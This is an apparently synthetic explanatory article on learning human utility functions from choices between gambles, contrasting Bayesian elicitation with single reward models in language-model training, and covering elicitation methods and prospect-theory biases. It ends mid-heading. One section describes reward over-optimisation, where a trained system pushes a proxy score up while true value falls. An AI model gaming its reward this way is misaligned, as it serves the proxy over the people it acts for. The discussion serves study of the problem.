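# Learning human utilities from choices between gambles while keeping the uncertainty, compared with fitting a single reward model

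## What a utility function is, and two separate choices in learning one

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that a person prefers whichever option has the higher number on average. Decision theorists use utility functions to describe how people choose, or ought to choose, when outcomes are uncertain. AI designers can also use them to represent what people want, so that a system can act for those people. The designers must infer this from evidence, usually answers to questions. One method, long familiar in economics and medicine, is to ask people to weigh gambles and infer a utility function from their answers. The Bayesian version of this method produces a probability distribution over all the utility functions that fit. Developers of language models mostly instead fit a single scoring function, called a reward model, to many judgements of the form "this answer is better than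 that one", and then train the language model to score well.

A single score will be somewhat wrong, and a system that optimizes it hard enough may produce results far from what anyone wanted. Whether it helps to keep the uncertainty about the score depends on details, starting with what the numbers mean.

### Lotteries and the four axioms

A lottery, or gamble, is a set of outcomes with stated probabilities. A coin toss for $100,000 or nothing is a lottery. So, in a degenerate way, is a cheque for $30,000, which pays one outcome with probability 1. If a lottery gives outcome x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂ and so on, its expected utility is

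EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

and expected utility theory holds that people prefer, or should prefer, the lottery for which this sum is larger.

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave a reason why someone's preferences should follow such a formula, starting from preferences rather than numbers. They proved that a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy four conditions if and only if some function u exists for which she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* discusses all four conditions.

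*Completeness* means that, of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or finds them equally good. According to the encyclopedia, it is doubtful that anyone must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. There is little such doubt about comparing sums of money.

*Transitivity* means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. A trader could offer someone who breaks this rule a series of exchanges, each of which she accepts, that leaves her with what she started with, minus a fee.

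*Continuity* requires that if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. No outcome may be so bad that she would refuse every gamble containing it. Many people say they would accept no chance of death for $10, but according to the encyclopedia, the same people would risk crossing a street to pick up a $10 bill. Measurement requires this axiom because it guarantees that the question "at what probability would you be indifferent?" has an answer.

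*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) explains *independence* with a biased coin. If the coin lands heads, two options give you the same lottery. If it lands tails, one gives you A and the other gives you B. Your preference between the two options must then match your preference between A and B, because the options are identical on heads. Independence makes the value of a lottery a weighted sum, but people are well known for violating it in experiments.

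By the theorem, if a person's preferences meet these four conditions, an observer can describe those preferences with a utility function. This holds however she actually makes her choices, even if she does no calculation.

### Zero, unit and curvature

As an example, consider one person's utility for sums of money between $0 and $100,000. We write amounts in thousands, so u(25) is her utility for $25,000. We set u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1, which we can do because the theorem doesn't fix the zero or the unit. If u represents her preferences, so does c·u + d for any positive c and any d, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit both represent temperature.

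Suppose she finds $25,000 for sure exactly as good as an even chance of $100,000 or nothing. Then u(25) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. On a scale from 1 to 5, the same answer would give u(25) = 3, which is also halfway up. Changing the scale preserves ratios of differences, so on either scale, going from nothing to $25,000 is worth as much to her as going from $25,000 to $100,000. Absolute levels and comparisons between people do depend on the scale. Two people may give identical answers to every such question even though $100,000 would transform one person's life and only ease the other's. The choice of zero and unit, called normalisation, therefore makes no practical difference for one function, but it matters when a system has to average over several.

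A ranking of outcomes contains much less than this. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one gamble gives even odds of prizes with utilities 2 and 4, and another gives even odds of prizes with utilities 0 and 5. Their average utilities are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble is better. Raising the 5 to 10 leaves the order of all four prizes unchanged, but the averages become 3 and 5, so the second gamble is now better. If we know only the order, we cannot tell which gamble she should take.

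Our person's utility curve flattens as the amount of money grows, so although the coin toss pays $50,000 on average, she would swap it for any sure sum above $25,000. That $25,000 is her certainty equivalent for the gamble, and the difference between it and the average payoff is her risk premium. In expected utility theory, the shape of the curve fully describes her attitude to risk. If it were straight, she would be indifferent between the toss and a sure $50,000, and if it bent upward, she would want more than $50,000 to give up the toss.

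To put a number on the bend we need something that does not change with the scale. The second derivative u'' will not do, since doubling all utilities doubles it. Dividing by the slope cures this, and gives the measure that bears the names of the economists Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt:

r(x) = −u''(x) / u'(x).

A convenient example is the power form, u(x) = (x/100)^a, with a greater than 0. It gives r(x) = (1 − a)/x, so she avoids risk when a is below 1, ignores it when a equals 1 and seeks it when a is above 1. Her certainty equivalent for the coin toss is 100 × (1/2)^(1/a), which is $25,000 when a = 0.5, $50,000 when a = 1 and about $71,000 when a = 2. When a is below 1, r(x) also falls as x grows. With a = 0.5, she would give up about $505 to avoid an even chance of gaining or losing $10,000 if she expected to receive $50,000, but only about $279 if she expected $90,000.

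If her preferences really do follow a power curve, one number determines her attitude to every gamble in the range, so she has to answer far fewer questions.

### One function, or a distribution over functions

Her answers may not determine the whole curve. We have three points on it: (0, 0), (25, 0.5) and (100, 1). If we join them with straight lines, u(50) is about 0.67. The power curve with a = 0.5 passes through the same points, but its u(50) is about 0.71. In *Nonparametric estimation of utility functions*, Gu, Bhattacharjya and Subramanian (2018) separate this uncertainty, about amounts nobody has asked about, from uncertainty caused by inconsistent answers. The first kind would remain even if she always answered consistently. It is usually considerable, because interviewers can ask only a few questions before the answers get worse.

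Bayesian statistics can keep track of both kinds. It starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible utility functions before any answers. A *likelihood* then gives the probability of each answer if a particular function were the true one. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1 yields the *posterior*, the distribution over functions given the answers.

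As a simple example, we ignore the earlier answer and assume that a can only be 0.3, 0.5 or 1, each with prior probability one third. We ask whether she would rather have the coin toss or a sure $20,000, and she picks the toss. The certainty equivalents for the three values of a are about $10,000, $25,000 and $50,000, so her choice is consistent with 0.5 and 1 but not 0.3. If we assume that people choose against their own utilities one time in ten, the likelihoods are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, and the posterior probabilities are about 5%, 47% and 47%.

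A *point estimate* is a single fitted function with no record of the others that fit nearly as well. Here it would be either a = 0.5 or a = 1, and the evidence doesn't favor either one. If she were offered a sure $35,000 in place of the toss, an assistant using a = 0.5 would accept it on her behalf, while one using a = 1 would turn it down. Only the posterior shows that it might be worth asking her again before making this decision.

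Treating a person's utilities as unknown quantities with a distribution took some time to become established. Chajewska and Koller (2013) complain in *Utilities as Random Variables* that traditional decision theory ignores this uncertainty and so has to elicit the entire utility function from each person afresh. In their example of prenatal testing, that means eliciting utilities for 66 distinct outcomes, even after simplification, at roughly ten an hour. They show how to compute both a patient's most probable utility function and the full posterior distribution, but they were not sure that the posterior would always be worth the extra computation.

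### Reward models and over-optimisation

Machine learning researchers kept the theorem's conclusion but mostly stopped using lotteries. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) traces how the field came to represent human preferences as scalar rewards and infer them from people's choices. The best-known product is the reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual construction, in which engineers take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and train it to give higher numbers to the responses that human annotators preferred. They fit it using the Bradley–Terry model, where the probability of preferring A to B is a logistic function of the difference between their scores. The engineers then train the language model itself to produce high-scoring responses, usually with a KL penalty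 that discourages its behaviour from moving away from that of a reference version. In this sense, the reward model is a point estimate of a utility function, which is then used as a training target.

Over-optimisation occurs when the system pushes such a proxy score so high that the true value behind it levels off or falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes the 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues that established the standard account. Nobody can measure true human utility directly during training, so Gao and colleagues used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators and fitted proxy models to its labels. As they optimised against a proxy, the gold score at first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, the distance that the KL penalty discourages, and later declined. A survey, *Reward Hacking in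 the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports the same pattern across alignment methods and model sizes.

An imperfect score does not have to behave like this. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant is numerically wrong everywhere but does no harm, because it ranks every option correctly. Adding 0.2 to all our person's utilities would not change her choices. But an assistant that mistook her a of 0.5 for an a of 1 would choose a 35% chance of $100,000 over a sure $30,000, raising the proxy from 0.30 to 0.35 and lowering her true utility from about 0.55 to 0.35. Average error is a poor guide to such damage. Liu and colleagues stress that the error that matters is the one at the option the optimiser picks, and an optimiser will tend to pick options whose scores are too high.

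### What to ask and what to keep

The gamble method and the reward model differ in two ways that discussions often conflate. People answer different kinds of questions, and the designer keeps a posterior with the gamble method but a single score with the reward model. A designer can change either choice without changing the other.

A question about a gamble is also a comparison ("this lottery or that sum?"), but unlike a plain comparison, it includes stated probabilities. In the money example, she will choose $50,000 over $20,000 whatever the value of a, so we would learn nothing about how her utility curve bends from a thousand such answers, whereas one well-chosen gamble can rule out half the candidates. Reward models do infer strengths of preference from plain comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry assumption that people choose more consistently when more is at stake. In *Beyond Ordinal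 Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) object that this assumption fails exactly where it matters. Annotators will almost unanimously prefer a text without an obvious spelling error to the same text with one, and accurate medical advice to dangerous advice, so the comparisons make the two improvements look equally important. They also prove that no algorithm with access only to such comparisons can always select the language model its developer would most prefer.

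Their remedy is to ask annotators how much they would pay for the better response. This is sensible for chatbot answers, but it assumes that utility is linear in money, so we can't use it to learn how our person's utility for money curves. Using gambles avoids that assumption but requires another, that people take the stated probabilities at face value.

Designers who learn utilities from gambles commonly keep only one curve. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (2024), for example, fitted one utility function to each of 15 participants, using their answers to questions about sure sums and chances of a €5,000 prize. Many researchers join the assessed points with straight lines. Gu and colleagues show that these lines are the average of the posterior that results from treating the utility curve as a Wiener process, a random path with independent steps, so researchers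 who keep only the lines discard the posterior's spread. Gu and colleagues' method keeps the spread, using a Gaussian process, a more flexible distribution over curves.

The same option exists for plain comparisons. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) combines the Bradley–Terry likelihood with Bayes' theorem to obtain a posterior over reward functions, and treats a wide posterior as a sign that many different functions would explain the data. The Bayesian reward models in *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey of uncertainty methods, learn a distribution over the model's weights instead of a single setting. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) infers a new posterior over the reward from a handful of demonstrations. An ensemble takes less computation: it trains several reward models and uses their disagreement as a rough measure of uncertainty.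 It counts as keeping the uncertainty only if a later step uses that disagreement, since averaging the models' scores gives a single function again.

| | Keep one function | Keep a posterior |
|---|---|---|
| **Ask about gambles** | Interpolated utility curves: straight lines through the answers, the practice Gu and colleagues criticise | Bayesian utility elicitation: the Gaussian process of Gu and colleagues |
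| **Ask for plain comparisons** | Standard reward models, as Liu and colleagues describe them | Bayesian or ensemble reward models, such as the posterior in *The Alignment Auditor* |

Some arguments for the right-hand column do not involve gambles. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies a game in which an AI assistant learns a person's utility from her preferences and may then act, do nothing or defer to her. The paper proves that when the person is not perfectly rational, the assistant will remain under her supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about her utility.

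Bayesian elicitation from gambles differs from a standard reward model both in the questions it uses and in keeping a posterior instead of a single estimate. If it does better, either difference could be the reason, and neither can replace the other. A posterior built from our person's choices between sure sums would correctly show that her attitude to risk is unknown, but more choices of that kind would never reduce the uncertainty. A single curve fitted to her answers about gambles captures how strongly she prefers one sum to another at the amounts she was asked about, but it doesn't show that its value at $50,000 is a guess.

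## Asking about gambles: standard gambles, certainty equivalents and trade-offs

A utility has to predict how a person chooses between lotteries, so to find out what $50,000 is worth to our person, a questioner has to ask her to choose between lotteries. People find it easy to rate outcomes on a scale from 0 to 100, but Wakker and Deneffe (1996) point out in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* that nothing links such ratings to expected utility. She might rate $25,000 at 40 and $50,000 at 60 without contradicting herself, since any numbers that rise with her preferences will do as ratings.

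### Anchors and descriptions

The questioner first picks a best and a worst outcome and gives them utilities of 1 and 0. For our person these anchors are $100,000 and nothing. In medicine they are usually full health and death, but not always. In *Feasibility of assessing utilities with a single-item standard gamble questionnaire*, Blome, Kähler and colleagues (2021) asked 150 German patients with low-risk melanoma about the side effects of interferon, a treatment for more dangerous melanomas. Their upper anchor was life without those side effects or a recurrence of the cancer, so a utility of 0.9 in their results does not mean 90% of full health.

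Death can be a poor lower anchor. Some people consider certain illnesses worse than death, which puts those outcomes below 0, where the ordinary procedure cannot measure them. Attema, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2020), in *A comparison of individual and collective decision making*, used only mild health states for this reason. Death is also a poor anchor for measuring small differences, such as the one between a good and an excellent breast reconstruction. In *What Rankings, Ratings, and Utilities Do Breast Cancer Patients Place*, interviewers used each patient's own most and least preferred results as anchors and valued seven others between them. To convert these values to the scale from death to full health, a questioner must also value the anchors on that scale. Suppose a patient finds a good result equal to a gamble with a 90% chance of the best result and a 10% chance of the worst. If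 the best has utility 1 and the worst 0.8 on that scale, the good result has utility 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98.

Health states, unlike sums of money, have to be described to the people valuing them. Blome and colleagues' scenario for mild-to-moderate side effects covered the injections and blood tests as well as the nausea, headaches and fatigue. In *Assessment of health state utilities*, people valued two sets of health states, one for adults and one for children. Interviewers had them rank each set before valuing it, and labelled the states with letters whose order gave no hint of severity. Practice questions help show who has misunderstood the task. Blome and colleagues had their patients start by valuing blindness in one eye and in both, and excluded 17 of the 150 whose utilities put outcomes in an illogical order, such as rating blindness in both eyes above blindness in one.

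Respondents also need the probabilities explained. The software in *Cognitive impairment and preferences for current health* displayed a grid of 100 faces and blacked out one for each percentage point of the risk of death.

### The standard gamble

In a standard gamble, the person compares a sure outcome x with a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The questioner changes p until she is indifferent. At that point the two options have equal expected utility, so

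u(x) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

The probability the person names is the utility of the sure sum. Our person has already answered this question for $25,000, where p was 50%, so u(25) = 0.5. Asking it about $50,000 gives us a utility that we could only guess from her earlier answers. If she names 71%, then u(50) = 0.71, which matches the power curve with a = 0.5, and the straight line's value of 0.67 was too low.

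*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) gives a typical medical wording of the standard gamble. The patient imagines that she has a condition that limits her in some specific way, and that a new drug, taken once, will cure her with probability p and otherwise kill her painlessly. She then says whether she would take it. If she is indifferent when p is 75%, her condition has a utility of 0.75.

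Attema and colleagues add a length of time. Their participants chose between 50 more years in a given health state and a gamble between 50 years in full health and death within a week. If each year in a state counts equally, the factor of 50 cancels from both sides of the equation, and the utility of the state is again p.

### Certainty equivalents

The questioner can instead hold the gamble fixed and adjust the sure amount. For the coin toss, our person's certainty equivalent was $25,000. The questioner then builds new gambles out of that answer, still using nothing but even chances:

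- An even chance of $25,000 or nothing is worth $6,250 to her, so u(6.25) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25.
- An even chance of $100,000 or $25,000 is worth $56,250 to her, so u(56.25) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

Further halving would give the sums with utilities of one eighth, three eighths and so on. If her utility follows a power curve, (x/100)^a = u, then the exponent is a = ln u / ln(x/100). All three of her answers give a = 0.5. One answer would have been enough if the questioner already knew that her utility followed a power curve, and the other two test that assumption. If she had said $10,000 instead of $6,250, the exponent from that answer would have been about 0.6, and the questioner would have had to decide whether she had made a mistake or the curve had a different shape.

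Chaining the questions like this keeps the probabilities simple, but it carries errors forward. If she had carelessly answered $30,000 to the first question, the next gamble would have been an even chance of $30,000 or nothing. She would correctly have valued it at $7,500, and the questioner would have recorded a utility of 0.25 for a sum whose true utility to her is 0.27. The unchained version keeps $100,000 and nothing as the prizes throughout and changes the chance of winning to 25% or 75%. Wakker and Deneffe note that the two versions must agree for anyone who maximises expected utility perfectly. She should therefore also value a 25% chance of $100,000 at $6,250, and a questioner with time can use one version to check the other.

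### Searching for the point of indifference

Both methods depend on finding the point where the person has no preference. Blome and colleagues asked for it directly, by having each patient write down the highest risk of sudden, painless death they would accept to avoid the side effects. The utility was 1 minus that risk. The mean utilities came within 0.02 of those from an earlier American study that had used a series of choices, but the medians differed by as much as 0.21. For mild-to-moderate side effects, the mean utility was 0.90 and the median 0.99, so at least half the patients would accept a risk of death of no more than 1%, while a minority who would accept far more pulled the mean down.

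According to *Time trade-off*, a review of methods for valuing health, the usual opinion is that a series of choices works better than a direct request. The series can be ordered in several ways. For example, suppose we want to find our person's utility for $50,000, and she is in fact indifferent at 71%.

With *binary search*, the questioner always tries the middle of the remaining range. At a 50% chance of $100,000 she takes the sure sum, at 75% the gamble, at 62.5% the sure sum, at about 69% the sure sum, and at about 72% the gamble. These five choices place her utility between 0.69 and 0.72, and two more would narrow that range to less than 0.01. Reaching a given precision takes the same number of choices whatever she prefers.

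With *titration*, the questioner changes the probability in small steps in one direction. If the probability starts at 95% and falls by 5 points at a time, she accepts the gamble down to 75% and refuses it at 70%, which takes six choices. For $5,000, whose utility to her is about 0.22, it would take 16. According to *Time trade-off*, people may notice that the length of the interview depends on their answers, and choose answers that let them finish sooner. In a downward titration, they can do this by refusing the gamble early, which makes the measured utility too high.

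With *ping-pong*, the questioner alternates between high and low values, narrowing the range from both ends: 100%, 0%, 90%, 10%, 80%, 20%, 70%. *A pilot Internet "Value of Health" Panel* instead used titration, running upwards from low probabilities, because of reports that people struggled to complete a ping-pong sequence.

The order of the questions can change the utilities people report, which wouldn't happen if they were consulting a fixed utility function. *The effect of search procedures on utility elicitations* (Lenert, Cher and Goldstein, 1998) describes a randomised trial in which healthy volunteers valued two conditions caused by Gaucher's disease: severe anaemia with an enlarged spleen, and chronic bone pain. They used one of two computer programs that were identical except for the search procedure. Titration gave average utilities between 0.10 and 0.15 higher than ping-pong. The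 difference persisted when the volunteers repeated the exercise in the second and third weeks, and their answers showed no sign of converging on one true value. Lenert and colleagues concluded that the process of asking heavily influences people's utilities and may create them.

The volunteers were imagining an illness they did not have, and people may well have firmer views about money. But a gap of that size would matter in the money example. If one search put u(25) at 0.56 and the other at 0.44, the fitted exponents would be about 0.42 and 0.59, and the implied certainty equivalents for the coin toss about $19,000 and $31,000. Asking more questions in the same order would not reveal the problem. Even a questioner who kept a posterior could, by using only one search procedure, become nearly certain of a value that another procedure would have moved.

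The first number the questioner mentions can also affect the answer. The review *Time trade-off* reports that this number acts as an anchor in the method it is named after, in which people trade years of life, rather than a risk of death, for better health. *Influenced from the start* describes an experiment on this effect that randomly assigned people to one of 11 starting points.

### Recording a point or a range

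A *choice list* shows the whole series of choices on one page. Our person might see the coin toss on the left of every row and sure sums of $10,000, $20,000, $30,000 and so on down the right. If she prefers the toss to $20,000 but prefers $30,000 to the toss, her certainty equivalent is between the two sums, which corresponds to an exponent between about 0.43 and 0.58.

Many researchers record a single number anyway. In *Trust me; I know what I am doing*, students worked through a list in steps of $1,000 and then a finer one in steps of $100, and the researchers averaged the two sums on either side of the switch. Attema and colleagues used the same two stages for probabilities, with steps of 10 percentage points and then 1. Taking the midpoint loses little when the final steps are this small. With our person's $10,000 steps, the midpoint would give an exponent of exactly 0.5, although anything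 from 0.43 to 0.58 fits her answers.

A coarse list can even leave the direction of someone's risk attitude unclear. Suppose a person takes the coin toss over $40,000 but prefers a sure $60,000 to the toss. She could be slightly averse to risk, indifferent to it or slightly fond of it. *The geometry of distributional preferences and a non-parametric identification approach* recommends adding a row where the sure amount equals the toss's average payoff, here $50,000. Her choice in that row shows whether she tends towards avoiding risk or seeking it.

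Researchers often design their lists to prevent contradictory answers. Attema and colleagues allowed only one switch per list, and the "Value of Health" panel's website would not let anyone accept a gamble and then reject it at better odds. This keeps the data consistent but removes evidence of how often a person makes mistakes, which is needed to calculate a posterior. The one-in-ten error rate in the earlier example was an assumption, and contradictory answers are one of the few kinds of evidence that could have corrected it.

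The questioner can also skip the search and ask only whether she would prefer $50,000 to a 60% chance of $100,000. If she takes the sure sum, u(50) is greater than 0.6, which on a power curve rules out any exponent above about 0.74. Boutilier (2014), in the lecture slides *Utility Elicitation*, calls this a bound query and describes it as easier to answer than a standard gamble but much less informative. It can also avoid the questions most prone to error. Chajewska and colleagues observe that people answer most reliably far from their point of indifference and make the most errors right beside it, where the last few questions of a full search fall. Their procedure keeps each answer as an inequality and may then move to a different outcome, depending on what would most help the decision at hand.

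### The trade-off method

All these procedures assume that the person uses the stated probability correctly. If she treats a 50% chance as though it were 40%, the questioner's equations are wrong. Wakker and Deneffe designed the trade-off method so that the probability cancels out of the equations.

The questioner chooses two small reference amounts, r and R, with R the larger, and a starting amount x₀ above both. The person then compares two gambles on the same coin:

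- x₀ on heads, R on tails;
- x₁ on heads, r on tails.

The second gamble is worse on tails, so x₁ must exceed x₀ to make up for it. The questioner raises or lowers x₁ until she is indifferent. Writing p for the probability of heads, this means that

p·u(x₁) + (1 − p)·u(r) = p·u(x₀) + (1 − p)·u(R),

and moving the terms around gives

p·[u(x₁) − u(x₀)] = (1 − p)·[u(R) − u(r)].

One such answer is of no use alone, because p and the utilities on the right are unknown. So the questioner repeats the comparison with x₁ in place of x₀, keeping the coin, r and R as they were, and finds the amount x₂ that makes her indifferent again:

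p·[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] = (1 − p)·[u(R) − u(r)].

The right-hand sides are identical, so the left-hand sides must be equal. Dividing both by p leaves

u(x₂) − u(x₁) = u(x₁) − u(x₀).

The steps from x₀ to x₁ and from x₁ to x₂ are worth the same to her as long as p is above zero and doesn't change between questions. Further questions give x₃, x₄ and so on, each higher in utility by the same amount.

In the money example, let r be nothing, R be $4,000 and x₀ be $16,000. Our person says that $16,000 on heads and $4,000 on tails is as good as $36,000 on heads and nothing on tails. Her next two answers are $64,000 and $100,000. The gaps between these amounts grow from $20,000 to $28,000 to $36,000, yet each gap is worth the same to her, so her utility curve flattens. Among power curves, only a = 0.5 makes the steps equal, because the square roots of 16, 36, 64 and 100 (the amounts in thousands of dollars)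 are 4, 6, 8 and 10.

Now suppose she treats the 50% chance of heads as 40%. Starting from $16,000, she would answer $49,000 and then $100,000. The square roots of these amounts, in thousands of dollars, are 4, 7 and 10, so the steps are wider but still equal, and the exponent still comes out as 0.5. The same weighting would lower her certainty equivalent for the original coin toss from $25,000 to $16,000, so the questioner would wrongly assign a utility of 0.5 to $16,000. In some theories, the weight people give to a probability also depends on whether it belongs to the better or the worse prize. The weights still cancel as long as heads always carries the better prize, which is why the reference amounts lie below x₀.

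Since p disappears, nobody has to know it. Wakker and Deneffe suggest gambles on real events, such as whether an operation will succeed, or even on the word "probably", as long as it means the same thing to the person each time. In one of their experiments, 54 students and medical residents imagined having one of two diseases that they could not tell apart. The usual operation would give them five years of life under one disease and six under the other. A new operation would give only two years under the first disease, and they had to say how many years under the second would make up for that. They had only a rough idea of how likely each disease was. Starting from 6 years, the average answers were 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5. On average, about five extra years at the bottom of the range were worth as much to them as about eight at the top.

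### What the methods cost, and where they fit

| | What the questioner adjusts | Indifference points needed for three utilities between the ends | Outcomes required |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard gamble** | The probability of the best outcome | 3 | Any that the person can rank |
| **Certainty equivalent** | The sure amount | 3 | A continuous scale, such as money |
| **Trade-off** | One prize in a gamble | 4 | Usually a continuous scale |

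The trade-off method takes an extra question because the questioner no longer treats the probability as known. If each indifference point takes five choices, measuring three utilities takes 15 choices with either of the other methods and 20 with this one. The trade-off method is also harder to answer, at least at first, because the person has to compare two gambles instead of a gamble and a sure thing. Wakker and Deneffe excluded 13 of the 54 people in their experiment on years of life. Five had given answers that implied more years were worse, and four could not name a lifespan long enough to make them indifferent in the last question.

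Each trade-off answer also depends on the one before it. If the errors in the answers are independent and of similar size, the error in the ninth value will be about three times that in the first. The questioner also can't fix both ends of the range. In a second experiment, about investments whose returns depended on an election, the finance researchers started from 100,000 marks and the students from 100,000 guilders. After four steps, they had reached averages of about 709,000 marks and 1,133,000 guilders. Our person's sequence reached $100,000 only because we chose starting amounts that would produce that result.

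Some people also use shortcuts. In the trade-off questions, 16 of Wakker and Deneffe's 81 participants added the same amount each time, which makes utility look like a straight line. In the certainty-equivalent questions, 20 calculated the average payoff, which has the same effect. A questioner cannot easily tell these people from those who really are indifferent to risk.

For money, the choice is therefore between certainty equivalents, which are quicker, and trade-offs, which are safer when people may misjudge the probabilities. If the questioner is willing to assume a power curve, a few answers of either kind will give the exponent. Both methods also work for years of life, but not for most states of health, because a questioner can't vary something like chronic pain in precise amounts. The standard gamble suits these cases because it varies a probability, which can take any value. However,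 it is the least pleasant method to answer when the worst outcome is death, and 22.3% of Blome and colleagues' patients agreed that the questions had upset them.

The standard gamble also works for outcomes that have no natural scale. In Boutilier's example, a buyer finds one car as good as a gamble with an 85% chance of her favourite and a 15% chance of her least favourite, so its utility is 0.85. A language model's replies have no natural scale either. A questioner could ask a user whether she would rather have one reply for certain or take a 60% chance of the best reply and a 40% chance of the worst, and her answer would bound that reply's utility for her.

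## Why answers about gambles are biased, and how to correct them

Certainty equivalents and standard gambles give the right utilities only if people weight outcomes by the stated probabilities, and most people don't. The errors tend to go in the same direction, so asking more questions of the same kind doesn't average them out.

### The Allais choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known counterexample to expected utility theory, which consists of two choices:

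- $1 million for certain, or a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing.
- An 11% chance of $1 million, or a 10% chance of $5 million.

Most people take the certain $1 million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. No utility function is consistent with both choices. If u(nothing) = 0, the first choice implies that u($1m) > 0.89u($1m) + 0.10u($5m), which simplifies to 0.11u($1m) > 0.10u($5m). The second implies that 0.11u($1m) < 0.10u($5m).

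The first choice is the second with an 89% chance of $1 million added to both options, and the independence axiom requires people to ignore anything that both options share. But the addition makes one option certain, and people will give up a lot to remove the last 1% chance of getting nothing.

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave 156 money managers a version of Allais's problem based on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. One option paid a sure $25,000. The other paid $25,000 if the change was below 30 points, nothing if it was between 30 and 35, and $75,000 if it was above 35. Most managers (68%) chose the sure $25,000. A second problem changed only the payoff below 30 points, which became nothing for both options, and 77% then chose the option that could pay $75,000. In all, 53% of the managers switched in the way Allais described. Carelessness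 would have led about as many to switch in the opposite direction, but the percentages imply that only about 8% did. The managers also can't have misread a stated probability, because the problems didn't give any.

### Probability weighting and loss aversion

Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky (1979) introduced, is the main attempt to describe how people choose between gambles. In this theory, unlike in expected utility theory, people replace each probability p with a decision weight w(p) and judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, with losses counting for more than equal gains.

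To measure both effects, Tversky and Kahneman recruited 25 graduate students for three one-hour sessions each. A computer showed a gamble beside seven sure sums, and the student chose between the gamble and each sum. A second list, with more closely spaced sums, then narrowed the range for the certainty equivalent. The students received a flat $25 and never played the gambles. According to Tversky and Kahneman, experiments with real payments find the same main violations of expected utility theory.

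They described the weights for gains with a formula that has one parameter, γ:

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ).

When γ is 1, the weight w(p) equals the probability p. The median estimate of γ was 0.61, which gives a 1% chance a weight of about 0.06, a 50% chance 0.42 and a 99% chance 0.91. People therefore give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to moderate and large ones.

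The students' median certainty equivalents for various chances of $100 show how this affects a measured utility function. The last two columns give the exponent of the power curve that each answer implies, first with the stated probabilities and then with the weights.

| Chance of $100 | Median certainty equivalent | Exponent, no weighting | Exponent, with weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $14 | 1.52 | 1.03 |
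| 25% | $25 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 50% | $36 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| 75% | $52 | 0.44 | 0.86 |
| 95% | $78 | 0.21 | 0.93 |

Without probability weighting, the same group appears to love risk when the chance is 5% and to be extremely averse to it when the chance is 95%. With weighting, all five exponents lie between 0.85 and 1.03, so the utility curve is close to a straight line. Part of this agreement arises because Tversky and Kahneman fitted the weighting formula to data that included these answers, but one extra parameter removes most of the variation. In *Lottery Equivalents*, McCord and de Neufville (1986) also list the utility function's dependence on the probabilities the questioner uses as a drawback of conventional methods.

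Loss aversion was just as visible. The median student wanted a possible gain of $61 before accepting an even chance of losing $25, and $202 before accepting an even chance of losing $100. Tversky and Kahneman estimated the loss-aversion parameter λ at 2.25, meaning that a loss counts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. Several later papers claimed that loss aversion depends on context and disappears when the stakes are small. Bleichrodt and L'Haridon (2023) reply in *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size* that these papers used a definition that can confuse loss aversion with probability weighting and with the shape of the utility curve.

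### Why two methods give two utilities

If a person finds $25,000 as good as a 50% chance of $100,000, she should name 50% when asked which chance of $100,000 is as good as $25,000. Hershey and Schoemaker (1985) tested this in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*. In four experiments, they asked people for a certainty equivalent and later for the matching probability, or in the reverse order. The probability questions gave systematically higher utilities.

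Probability weighting alone can't explain this. Someone who treats 50% as 42% should do so in both questions, so her answers should still match.

Wakker and Deneffe found a similar gap. They used their trade-off method, in which probability weights cancel, to find numbers of years of life with utilities of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 for each person. They then asked 20 of the participants standard-gamble questions about those numbers of years. The average answers were 0.535, 0.698 and 0.875. For money, the averages were 0.358, 0.563 and 0.793, which are closer but still significantly too high. Certainty equivalents differed much less from the trade-off results, and for money the difference wasn't significant. Everyone answered the questions in the same order, so fatigue or practice may have contributed.

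Loss aversion may explain this. In a standard gamble, the sure sum stays fixed while the probability changes, so people may think of that sum as already theirs. They then see the gamble as a chance to gain or lose relative to it, and because losses count for more, they demand a high probability of winning. In a certainty-equivalent question, the sure sum changes, and people seem to take the worst outcome as their reference point instead, so no outcome feels like a loss.

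### Working the correction

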